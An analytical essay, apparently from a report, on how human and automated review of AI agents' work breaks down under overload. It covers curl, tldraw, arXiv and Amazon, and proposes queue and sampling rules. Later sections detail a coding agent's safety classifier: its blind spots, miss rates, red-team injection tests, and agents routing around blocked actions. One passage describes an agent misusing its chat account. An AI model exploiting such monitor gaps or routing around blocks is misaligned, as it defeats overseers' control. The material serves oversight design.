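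More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the statements with the platforms' summary reports to find contradictions, and with the underlying posts to check whether platforms left out or misdescribed decisions. But regulators would still need to know when items entered and left the review queue.

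Volunteers review new Wikipedia articles from a public list that shows how long each has waited. Wikipedia asks search engines not to list a new article until someone has reviewed it or 90 days have passed. After 90 days, articles still in the queue can appear in search results unreviewed, so a long backlog both delays review and removes the protection that waiting was supposed to provide. Volunteers also organise drives to clear the list. Researchers could use the list's history to test for windup by checking whether reviewers reject more acceptable articles after a long backlog than after a short one.

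### Meta's retreat from automatic removal

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would focus its software on illegal content and the most serious violations. For less serious violations, it would usually wait for a user report before acting. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes.

This could be the end of a long overshoot. Meta expanded automatic removal while reviewers were scarce, kept removing large amounts of content after they returned, and eventually decided it was removing too much. But the retreat came almost five years after the shortage began, and anyone who attributes the excess to windup would have to explain why it lasted that long. Meta also had other reasons to expand automation, including better software and public pressure to remove more. An error rate of 10% to 20% shows that the company was stopping many harmless posts, but not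 that overloaded reviewers were the cause.

The rest of the announcement points to other causes. Meta also ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and a shortage of moderators explains neither change. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited the recent elections as a sign that public attitudes towards speech had changed, and the announcement came two weeks before a new US president took office. In control terms, Meta chose a new setpoint by deciding to leave up posts it had previously tried to remove.

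Waiting for user reports may also make the remaining enforcement more dependent on people. In the quarter when YouTube removed a record number of videos, users flagged videos more than 15.5 million times, but ordinary users were the first to flag only about 382,000 of the videos removed. Several people may flag the same video, and software may find it before they do, so the share of justified reports could be much higher than a comparison of these figures implies. Still, a platform that replaces automatic detection with user reports needs a way to sort through many unfounded complaints, and its moderators may have more to review for each post they remove.

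## Cases in which organisations tightened or closed review

When reviewers at the company in He and colleagues' study ran short of time, more code went through unread. Other organisations have turned work away instead. A closure may be a proportionate response to an overload that shows no sign of ending, though it can look like overcorrection because it comes abruptly and shuts out good work along with bad.

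### How to tell whether a closure goes too far

A restriction is overcorrection if it costs more than the errors it prevents, or if it continues after the problem that prompted it has gone. Suppose reviewers spend *c* hours on each submission, a share *p* of submissions are useful, and a useful one saves the organisation *v* hours. Accepting submissions is worthwhile only if

*p · v > c*

If a review takes three hours and 15% of submissions are useful, reviewers spend 20 hours for every useful submission. At 5%, they spend 60. If a useful submission saves 40 hours, the organisation should close review when the share falls to 5% and reopen it when the share recovers to 15%, because staying closed after that would lose more time than it saved.

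The formula leaves out the harm from faulty submissions that get past reviewers, and counting that harm would strengthen the case for closing. It also leaves out limits on reviewers' time. A team that receives more worthwhile submissions than it can read must refuse or postpone some.

### Four changes at curl in one year

curl is a free tool for transferring data, with about thirty billion installations by the estimate of its founder, Daniel Stenberg. Anyone can report a security flaw in it. When the project still paid for such reports, its security team of seven received three or four a week, according to Stenberg, and usually replied within an hour. Most of the reports identified no security problem. During 2025, the team received more and more "AI slop", reports that people had generated with AI and that wasted the reviewers' time.

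In 2026, curl changed how it takes reports four times:

| From | Change | Reason | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | No more payments for reports | AI slop | Kept when curl reversed the next change |
| February | Reports go to GitHub instead of HackerOne, a platform for security reports | AI slop | Reversed after a month |
| July | No reports at all | More than one report a day, mostly good | Ended on schedule |
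| 26 October | Researchers report less serious flaws in public | Continuing overload | No end date |

The project kept receiving good reports after it ended payments. The change might have discouraged some useful AI-assisted work, since Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and slop was no longer a problem. About 15% to 16% of reports identified a confirmed vulnerability, a share at least as high as before AI slop became common.

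It's less clear that ending payments got rid of the slop. The number of reports fell sharply in February, but Stenberg (2026) suspected in *curl security moves again* that the move to GitHub was partly responsible. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects also told him they were getting more and better reports, which suggests that AI tools had improved.

Payments therefore did not resume after the slop that prompted their removal had stopped. It is hard to call this an overcorrection, though, because the overload got worse and payments would probably have attracted even more reports.

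By May, curl was receiving reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg wrote that he spent almost all his days on them (*curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). In mid-June, the team had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, five more than a week earlier (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 2026). Three days later, Stenberg announced that the project would handle no vulnerability reports in July, except for customers with paid support (*curl summer of bliss*, 2026).

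Curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for 33 days. At one report a day, with 15% genuine, the pause would have delayed reports of about five real vulnerabilities. Larionova objected in *Curl Project Suspends Vulnerability Reports for July 2026, Leaving Security Risks Unaddressed* that the pause exposed users to significant risks. The programme that catalogues known vulnerabilities also told curl that the programme's rules require a response to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg replied that the body above curl in that programme could handle any emergency.

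No emergency came up during the pause. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and worked on features they had neglected. He didn't yet know whether attackers had taken advantage of the month, but said he would be surprised if they had.

One quiet month is weak evidence that the pause was safe, because serious flaws in curl are rare. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one that could, in unlikely conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Stenberg writes that the team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The previous curl flaw with this severity rating dated from October 2023. At one every three years, the chance of such a report in any month is about 3%, though AI tools have probably raised it. If the researcher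 had reported this flaw on 1 July, the report could have waited more than a month.

Stenberg had feared an avalanche of reports when the intake reopened, but curl received only seven in the first week, one of which was a confirmed vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, August issues of *Daniel's week*). That was roughly the rate in May, with no sign of the thirty or so reports that people might have saved up in July. The following week was also quiet. Some reporters may have lost interest or gone elsewhere. Closing an intake doesn't necessarily create a backlog of reports, but any flaws that nobody reported remain in the code.

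By October, the maintainers were overloaded again. The project now asks researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. Stenberg concedes that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers have slightly more time to exploit a flaw. The change is mainly an attempt to find more reviewers, although he also wants to reject more reports of flaws that would never affect a real user.

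### Projects that stopped accepting outside code

Steve Ruiz, who created the drawing tool tldraw, announced in January 2026 that the project would automatically close all pull requests from outsiders, though they could still report bugs and join discussions. The project had received many AI-generated pull requests that looked fine but came with misleading context. His main argument, as summarised in hapticpaper's *tldraw pauses external contributions due to AI slop* (2026), was that an open pull request is a promise of careful review. Ruiz had expected to have to defend the decision, but Feedbagel's *tldraw Implements Policy to Automatically Close Low-Quality AI Pull Requests* quotes him calling the response "surprisingly positive".

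Ruiz described the closure as temporary, until GitHub provided better tools for managing contributions. CodeNote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* reports that GitHub let projects disable or restrict pull requests in February. But tldraw stayed closed, and five months after the first announcement Ruiz reaffirmed the policy for different reasons. In remarks quoted by Latent Space, he said his team now wrote code with more discussion and more agents, and he also cited changes in security and in how people contribute in public.

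The original problem may well have remained, even though the restriction looks as if it outlasted its reason, because GitHub's new settings help a project shut out contributions but not find the good ones. Outside code had also become less valuable to tldraw. If maintainers can have their own agent write a change, a stranger's version saves them little time and still needs review. In the formula, a low *p* justified the closure at first, and the fall in *v* may have justified keeping it.

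Other projects have closed to different degrees. The terminal program Ghostty rejects unsolicited AI-generated pull requests from passing contributors but accepts AI-assisted work under certain conditions. The web browser project Ladybird stopped taking any public pull requests on 5 June. CodeNote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* reports that Jazzband, a group that maintained 84 Python projects, announced it was shutting down. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, expects large open-source projects to close contributions completely.

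GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) notes that contributing was once much harder, which filtered for people who cared about a project but also kept others out. It argues that too much friction excludes people and their ideas, while too little strains trust. People often become maintainers by first contributing small changes, so a project that turns newcomers away could have fewer reviewers in a few years, which may hurt it more than losing their code.

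Nobody knows how much good code projects have lost to these closures, because nobody reviews the pull requests that software closes automatically. A project could estimate the loss by reviewing a random sample of them.

### arXiv's limits on papers without new research

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review, and volunteer moderators check what they submit. On 31 October 2025, in *Attention Authors* (2025), it announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Review articles summarise existing research and position papers argue for an opinion, so neither needs new results.

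arXiv said that it had been receiving a flood of papers for several years and that AI had made papers of these kinds especially quick to write. The news site 404 Media reports that it was getting hundreds of review articles a month. arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of old rules, not as a new policy.

The limit does not apply to ordinary research papers, so it is much narrower than a full closure. It still delays good surveys along with bad ones, and a survey of a fast-moving subject may be out of date by the time a journal accepts it. Some authors can post elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, responded by inviting Stanford authors to publish such papers there.

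arXiv has also passed the work of judging these papers to journals and conferences, whose reviewers may be overloaded too. Whether the limit goes too far depends on how many of the papers it stops are good. arXiv could get a rough idea by counting how many authors return with proof of acceptance, although some good papers will never come back.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours. According to the *Financial Times* report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

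Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, in which an engineer followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. But Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the *Financial Times* had seen an earlier version of a meeting document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents. The reference was deleted before the meeting. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that Amazon has provided no data that would let outsiders check the causes.

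The evidence for a wider, temporary restriction is somewhat better. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, citing a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, describes extra safety steps for changes to about 335 important systems. Treadwell called these steps temporary in the documents and said they would add "controlled friction". According to the same report, AI had let engineers ship more code, which caused problems in the usual review process.

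Unlike the closures at curl and tldraw, which gave reviewers less to read, a sign-off rule would give senior engineers more to read when the volume of code was already rising. This would resemble windup, in which a controller keeps increasing its command to an actuator already at its limit. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* made a similar criticism of compulsory peer review after an earlier incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, pointing out that the remedy needs the people Amazon has been laying off. Amazon denies that the sign-off rule exists, so the case is poor evidence of windup.

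There is also little sign of a lasting clampdown on AI. In a memo published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), Amazon's engineering leaders urged developers in October to start using AI in their daily work as soon as possible. They also warned against turning measures such as the number of code changes into targets, which the company in He and colleagues' study had done.

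### Why these cases can't show how common overcorrection is

Sharp reactions make news far more often than small adjustments, so a list of closures is weak evidence of what most overloaded organisations do. For example, the projects in Agarwal and colleagues' study that came to review more of their agents' code had no need to announce it.

The cases also lack comparison groups, so they can't show what would have happened without the restrictions. Stenberg offers one informal comparison, with several other security teams he belongs to. Those teams didn't pause in July, and their flood of reports had not really slowed by early August. The pause may therefore have contributed to curl's quiet August, but Stenberg names none of those projects and gives no figures, and he thinks the effect may depend on the details of each project.

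Several other open-source projects followed curl's example and took time off. Researchers could compare the reports these projects received before and after the break with those received by similar projects that stayed open. The comparison would be imperfect, because the most exhausted teams were probably the most likely to take a break.

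## How review can be designed to degrade gracefully

curl's July pause had a start date, an end date and an exception for customers with paid support, and Stenberg announced all three beforehand. That made it a simple case of graceful degradation, a planned loss of less important functions under overload that keeps the most important ones working. For the team of ten that can properly review 300 items a day, planning means deciding before 400 arrive which items will go unread, what will happen to them, and how the team will return to normal.

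### Four anti-windup methods as review rules

Each of the engineers' remedies for windup may have a counterpart in review. The counterparts below are untested proposals, and a team would have to find its own settings by trial.

| Method | Trigger | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-calculation | Agents submit more than reviewers properly read | Slow the agents in proportion to the unread load | Agents sit idle |
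| Conditional integration | Reviewers are saturated | Add no review rules and tighten no thresholds | A justified new check may have to wait |
| Clamping | The backlog reaches a fixed size | Give items that expire a safe default, usually refusal | Some good work is lost or late |
| Smooth transfer | The backlog is gone and reviewers catch errors at their usual rate | Return to normal output and normal rules in steps | Full speed comes back later |

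Back-calculation uses the gap between the correction demanded and the correction delivered to adjust whatever sets the demand. In review, the agents' output sets the demand, so a company could cut the agents' daily allowance every evening by half the gap between items submitted and items properly reviewed. If the agents start at 400 items a day and reviewers can properly review 300, the allowance falls to 350, then 325, then about 313, and the backlog levels off at 200 items instead of growing by 100 a day. If the company cuts by only a fifth of the gap, the backlog levels off at 500. Clearing the backlog requires an allowance below 300 for a while. For example, setting it each day to 300 minus a tenth of the backlog would clear half the backlog in about seven working days.

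Reviewers could defeat this rule by skimming. If they read 400 items for nine minutes each, the gap disappears and the agents run at full speed, so the company should count only reviews that meet its standard. It also shouldn't react too fast, or one reviewer's sick day will slow every agent.

The freeze on new rules should block only changes that add to reviewers' work. A team that forbids all changes to its rules can't remove the ones that are overloading it. The freeze's engineering counterpart needs the same refinement, because a controller that stops all adding up at its limit can get stuck there. If the security team wants a second reviewer on 20 database changes a day, at 12 minutes each, it has to name 240 minutes of other daily reviewing that will stop. It could still add a rule that software enforces without reviewers.

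With a cap of 600 items and 300 reviews a day, no item waits much more than two working days. If 400 items arrive each day, the queue reaches the cap after six days, and from then on 100 items a day expire. What happens to those items matters more than the size of the cap. Meta's pandemic rules and Wikipedia's 90-day limit both end the wait by letting the content through. Doing the same with an agent's action would mean running it without review. Refusing expired items is safer, but if agents automatically resubmit them, the backlog moves to another queue.

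Smooth transfer matters most for rules that piled up while nobody could enforce them. The security team in the earlier example could start with the checks its reviewers had actually been applying, much as a controller can take over from an operator's last setting. It could then bring in the rest of its ten restrictions one at a time and drop those that no longer prevent anything.

The freeze would have changed little at the company in He and colleagues' study, where the demand for human review was already falling. The problem there was that unread work went into the product, and slowing the agents and capping the queue address that.

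### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

These rules control how much people review but not which items. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, sorts agents' actions into three groups. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead. Medium-risk actions go ahead with a notice to the operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval.

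Sorting alone may not reduce the load enough. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype built by an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. The prototype automatically approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. At that rate, a company whose agents took 10,000 actions a day would still have 1,000 to review, more than three times what the team of ten can check.

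It's also hard to say what is reversible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's state to just before the first error would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. In one run they describe, an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague a question renamed its own chat account after that colleague, sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would not have changed the account's name back.

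A language model labelled these runs, and most involved answering research questions, so the shares may differ for coding agents. But the example suggests a stricter test of reversibility, based on whether a named person can undo every effect outside the agent's workspace, and how quickly. An edit to a file under version control passes this test, but an email doesn't.

The engineers in Vorwerck's article reserve similar actions for human review. One at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people, and one at Gusto checks every action by hand when he works on production systems. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so the examples show how some careful users decide what to review, but not how most users do.

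### Limiting intake without judging content

Somebody or something has to judge each item in order to sort it by harm, which takes reviewers' time or relies on software that can be wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* avoids this by counting instead. It concerns institutions such as patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit work and AI has made submissions cheap to write. Proper review is possible only while

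*V · L ≤ C*

where *V* is the number of submissions, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs and *C* is the reviewer time available. Hiring raises *C*, but if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

The proposal estimates *L* from features that software can count, such as the length of a patent application and its number of claims. It divides each count by the usual (median) count in that field to get *xᵢ*, then multiplies the results:

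*S = ∏ max(1, xᵢ)^wᵢ*

The weights *wᵢ* would come from records of how long past reviews took. For code, the counts might be lines changed, files touched and outside services used. With all weights at 1, a change with twice the usual count of each scores 8. A change ten times the usual length, but with a fifth of the usual files and services, scores 10, because any count below the median contributes a factor of 1. Without that floor it would score 0.4, and an author could offset a very long change with small counts elsewhere.

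Ordinary submissions go straight into the queue. Those that exceed a threshold score, or the submitter's allowance, also get in, but each requires an identified person to spend some time. In the paper's illustration, the submitter waits at an office that checks identity documents. The wait is two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a submission at eight times the threshold takes 16 hours. The illustration shows only that such a system is possible, and the paper doesn't recommend it.

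A company that runs its own agents doesn't need waiting rooms, since it can set a quota for each team. An open-source project that receives code from strangers is closer to the situation the proposal was written for. Either could adopt the proposal's cap on reviewing time, under which reviewers work through the queue for a fixed number of hours, such as 100 a week for the whole office, and carry over whatever they haven't finished. They never have to hurry, even if the score underestimates how long an item takes. But the cap doesn't keep the queue short, so the institution also has to limit what it admits.

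No institution has tried the full scheme. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, it postponed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone. Most of that advantage disappeared if submitters learned to get around the score within about six years. An agent told to fit a change under a set of numerical limits may get around it in minutes. The limit on the number of submissions holds up better, and *Flow-by-Flow* treats it and the cap on reviewing time as the core of the design.

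A limit that ignores content also delays an urgent security fix as much as it delays a trivial change. It therefore seems better suited to controlling how much enters the queue than to setting the order in which people read it.

### Stopping or proceeding when no reviewer is free

AWS warns that agents can stall indefinitely if an approval request has no time limit. It recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or applying a safe default. When the whole team is overloaded, the second reviewer has a queue too, so many requests will end in the default.

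Let *p* be the probability that the waiting action is harmful, *H* the damage if it is, and *D* the cost of delaying it if it's harmless. Stopping is better when

*p · H > (1 − p) · D*

If 1% of such actions are harmful and a delay loses one hour of work, stopping is worthwhile when the damage would exceed 99 hours of work. A change that would take ten hours to repair if it were faulty can go ahead, but deleting a customer database should wait.

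During an overload, *D* rises. If the delay wastes 16 hours instead of one, the break-even point rises to 1,584 hours, so a company that recalculates each time will let more dangerous actions through just when nobody is checking them. This would be right if its estimates were right, but *p* is usually a guess, and the people waiting know how much time the delay wastes much better than how much damage the action could do. A company can protect itself by deciding in advance which irreversible actions always wait, however long the queue is.

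Stopping can also cause damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and one that stops while repairing an outage prolongs it. Before an agent starts a task like these, the team should agree on a state it can safely return to.

Claude Code's auto mode refuses actions without stopping the agent. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, an action doesn't run if the automated check returns no verdict. When the check repeatedly blocks an agent and no person is available to ask, the agent continues with the rest of its task. In an earlier version, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the run ended at that point. Continuing saves more of the work, but it also gives the agent more chances to find another way to get the result the check was blocking.

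Unreviewed decisions should also have milder consequences, as when YouTube withheld penalties for most videos that software removed without human review. If software refuses a change, a company could hold the change instead of deleting it and leave the refusal out of the developer's record. It could release an unreviewed change to a small share of users first and keep the old version ready to restore. Since mild refusals draw fewer complaints, someone should check a random sample of them.

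### What 300 reviews can show about 10,000 actions

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day and the team has time to carefully review 300 of them afterward. It reviews the 200 actions ranked riskiest to find harm, and a random 100 of the other 9,800 to measure how much harm the ranking misses.

After 20 days, the team has read 2,000 random actions. If 20 of them contain faults, the estimated fault rate is 1%, with a 95% range of

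*1% ± 1.96 · √(0.01 · 0.99 / 2,000) ≈ 0.6% to 1.4%*

The agents took 196,000 actions outside the riskiest group in those 20 days, so between about 1,100 and 2,800 of those actions were faulty. The random reviews found 20. These reviews correct almost none of the faults, but without them the team wouldn't know that the rest exist.

If the team finds no faults in the 2,000 sampled actions, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 0.15%, which still allows for nearly 300 faults among the 196,000 actions. A random sample is even less useful against rare disasters. A disastrous action that occurs once in 100,000 would happen about twice in the 20 days, and the sample would almost certainly miss both. Only the ranking, or a gate that stops such actions beforehand, offers any protection against them.

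The sample can also show whether the fault rate is rising. At a rate of 1%, the team expects to find ten faults in ten days of random reviews. It would find sixteen or more about 5% of the time if the rate had not changed, and about 84% of the time if the rate had doubled.

These ranges assume that reviewers notice every fault and that faults occur independently. If reviewers catch only 70% of planted faults, the 20 faults they found imply that the sample contained about 29, a rate of 1.4%. If one agent produced 15 of the 20, the range should be much wider than the one the formula gives. Sampling at most one action from each session would reduce this second problem, though the team would then have to give longer sessions more weight.

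### Automated reviewers as added capacity

An automated reviewer can check all 10,000 actions. It's best to treat it as extra capacity with its own misses and false alarms, and to count its reviews separately from people's. The best-documented example is the classifier in auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the trial with 1,053 testers.

In the process Anthropic describes, edits inside the project and actions that only read files skip the classifier. For most other actions, a fast first stage gives only a yes or no and blocks uncertain cases. A slower second stage then reasons about whatever the first stage blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions.

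| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 invented cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The two stages make sense as a way to save review time. If people had to check every block, the first stage alone would give them about 850 false alarms per 10,000 actions, nearly three times what the team of ten can read. Adding the second stage would reduce that to 40, but it also makes the classifier miss more harmful actions.

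Most blocks don't reach a person. The agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt and takes no reviewer time.

The 17% is about nine misses out of only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

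Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the classifier. Apollo inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions, shared some of the successful ones so that Anthropic could improve the classifier, and kept others back for a second test. Anthropic reports that the miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%. That overstates the improvement, because it includes attacks Anthropic had already seen. On the attacks Apollo kept back, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If it had first missed 12% of these too, it would now miss nearly 8%. That is still a clear improvement, but a test with invented attacks doesn't measure the miss rate in ordinary use.

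In a second outside test, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with instructions hidden in outside content, and none succeeded in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts, so the test can hardly measure what auto mode's classifier adds.

The comparison from real use has a selection problem because it includes only flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and 20 of each kind contained such harm. If the safety systems flagged all 20 in both groups, along with 297 harmless manual sessions and 813 harmless auto mode sessions, the rates would be 20 in 317 (6.3%) and 20 in 833 (2.4%), even though both kinds of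 session were equally dangerous.

The two groups probably also did different work. Users like the engineer at Gusto switch to manual approval for production systems, where an error does the most damage. The sessions came only from accounts that had allowed Anthropic to use their data, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic would have to assign the two modes at random to settle the question, or at least report harm as a share of all sessions.

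The classifier's restricted view also limits the kinds of review it can do. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the log contradicted the agent's error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An automated reviewer that read the whole log might have noticed the contradiction. Much of that evidence is in the tool results, which auto mode's classifier doesn't receive by design, so a company that wants to catch honest mistakes as well as dangerous commands may need a second automated reviewer that sees more of the log.

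Any such reviewer may become less effective, because several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Who decides after three blocks in a row

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either limit.

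This gives people the cases in which the agent keeps trying something and the classifier keeps blocking it, which are probably harder than average. The people may not be tired, though, because someone in auto mode sees few prompts. A prompt that follows three blocks is also more likely to be dangerous than an ordinary one, and people miss a smaller share of harmful items when those items are common.

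The user may be unprepared rather than tired. They have probably been doing something else, perhaps while several agents ran at once, and haven't followed the steps that led to the prompt. They also want the agent to continue, and approving the action lets it do so immediately.

Users may also have learned from experience to expect a false alarm, since Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If each false alarm had a 0.4% chance and they were unrelated, the odds of three in a row would be about one in 16 million. A run of three therefore almost always has a common cause, and the user has to work out whether the classifier is missing information or the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't.

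A careless approval does limited damage because it lets one action through and the classifier then checks the next. A user who gets annoyed and switches to manual mode may lose more protection. Auto mode suspends overly broad standing permissions, such as one that allows any Python program, but Claude Code restores them when the user leaves auto mode. Actions that the classifier would have checked can then run unchecked.

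When a user tells the agent in conversation that a blocked action is allowed, auto mode requires the message to name the action and what makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent may overwrite. One improvement would be to require the same detail in the prompts that appear after three blocks. This would be tedious if it happened often, but few users would have to do it more than occasionally. Researchers could test whether it helps by repeating the tester trial with the dangerous command in one of these prompts, since the original trial covered only ordinary ones.

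### Protecting attention and skill

Sorting and sampling work only if reviewers can still recognise a fault. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI wears down the attention and skill that oversight needs. They propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts, so that no single person has to oversee a long-running agent. To preserve skill, reviewers would regularly do the underlying work without AI. They would sometimes record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, and their employers would drop targets that reward volume.

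Their paper also describes how poor review could make agents worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Savla and Frazzoli's threshold rule also relies on rest, but a manager can't observe how rested a reviewer is. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and using missed ones to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. Planted errors are probably too rare to show when a reviewer needs a break, though. If one item in 50 contains one, a reviewer who reads 30 items a day sees one about every other day. A team would do better to schedule breaks in advance and use several weeks of results from planted errors to decide whether there are enough breaks.

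All of this reduces throughput. If the ten reviewers spent a tenth of their time on breaks and a tenth on work without AI, they would review 240 items a day instead of 300. Reviewers who caught 60% of faults before would have to catch 75% to find as many in total. If the other 60 items wait instead of going live unread, the result is delay rather than missed faults.

Breaks are more likely to raise the catch rate that much if it fell because reviewers were exhausted than if it fell because they had learned to expect harmless items. The benefit of practising without AI is harder to estimate, because it may not appear until years later, when an agent fails in a way that only someone who knows the work would recognise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may also resist, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI.

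### What to measure

A team can apply these rules only if it knows when it's saturated. It can be saturated even when its backlog is short, and four measures together are a better guide than backlog length alone.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Items that a person reviewed, as a share of all items, including automatic approvals | Skimming |
| Depth | Share of the faults found by a second reviewer with plenty of time that the first reviewer also found | Faults that both overlook |
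| Reading time | Median minutes of active reading, compared among items of similar size | Slow but inattentive reading |
| Catch rate | Share of planted faults that reviewers find | Kinds of fault that nobody planted |

The measures are most informative when read together. If coverage rises while reading time falls, reviewers are probably skimming. Mitchell and colleagues would also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reading time that doesn't increase when the agent's work gets more complex. Either could also mean that the agents have improved or that reviewers have become more practised. The catch rate helps to distinguish these explanations from skimming, because an improvement in the agents wouldn't cause reviewers to miss deliberately planted faults.

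To reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, a team needs about 80 planted faults before the change and 80 after it. If each of the ten reviewers sees two a week, each set of 80 takes four weeks. The planted faults must be harmless if someone approves them, as in Anthropic's trial, and the team should also record how often reviewers refuse harmless items.

Planting many faults makes faults less rare, which can sharpen reviewers' attention. That is useful in itself, but it means the measured detection rate will be somewhat higher than the rate for real faults.

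*Flow-by-Flow* describes how an institution could find the load limit that Reid and colleagues leave open. The institution plots errors against daily workload for each type of task, then sets the limit safely below the point where errors begin to rise. This works only if the error count includes errors that reviewers missed, so the institution needs second reviews or planted faults before it can draw the plot.

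Mitchell and colleagues point out that measuring reviewers this closely is workplace surveillance. Managers could use the data to judge individual performance, and reviewers who know this may start looking for the planted faults instead of the real ones. Reporting results only for the whole team reduces that risk but hides which reviewer needs a break.
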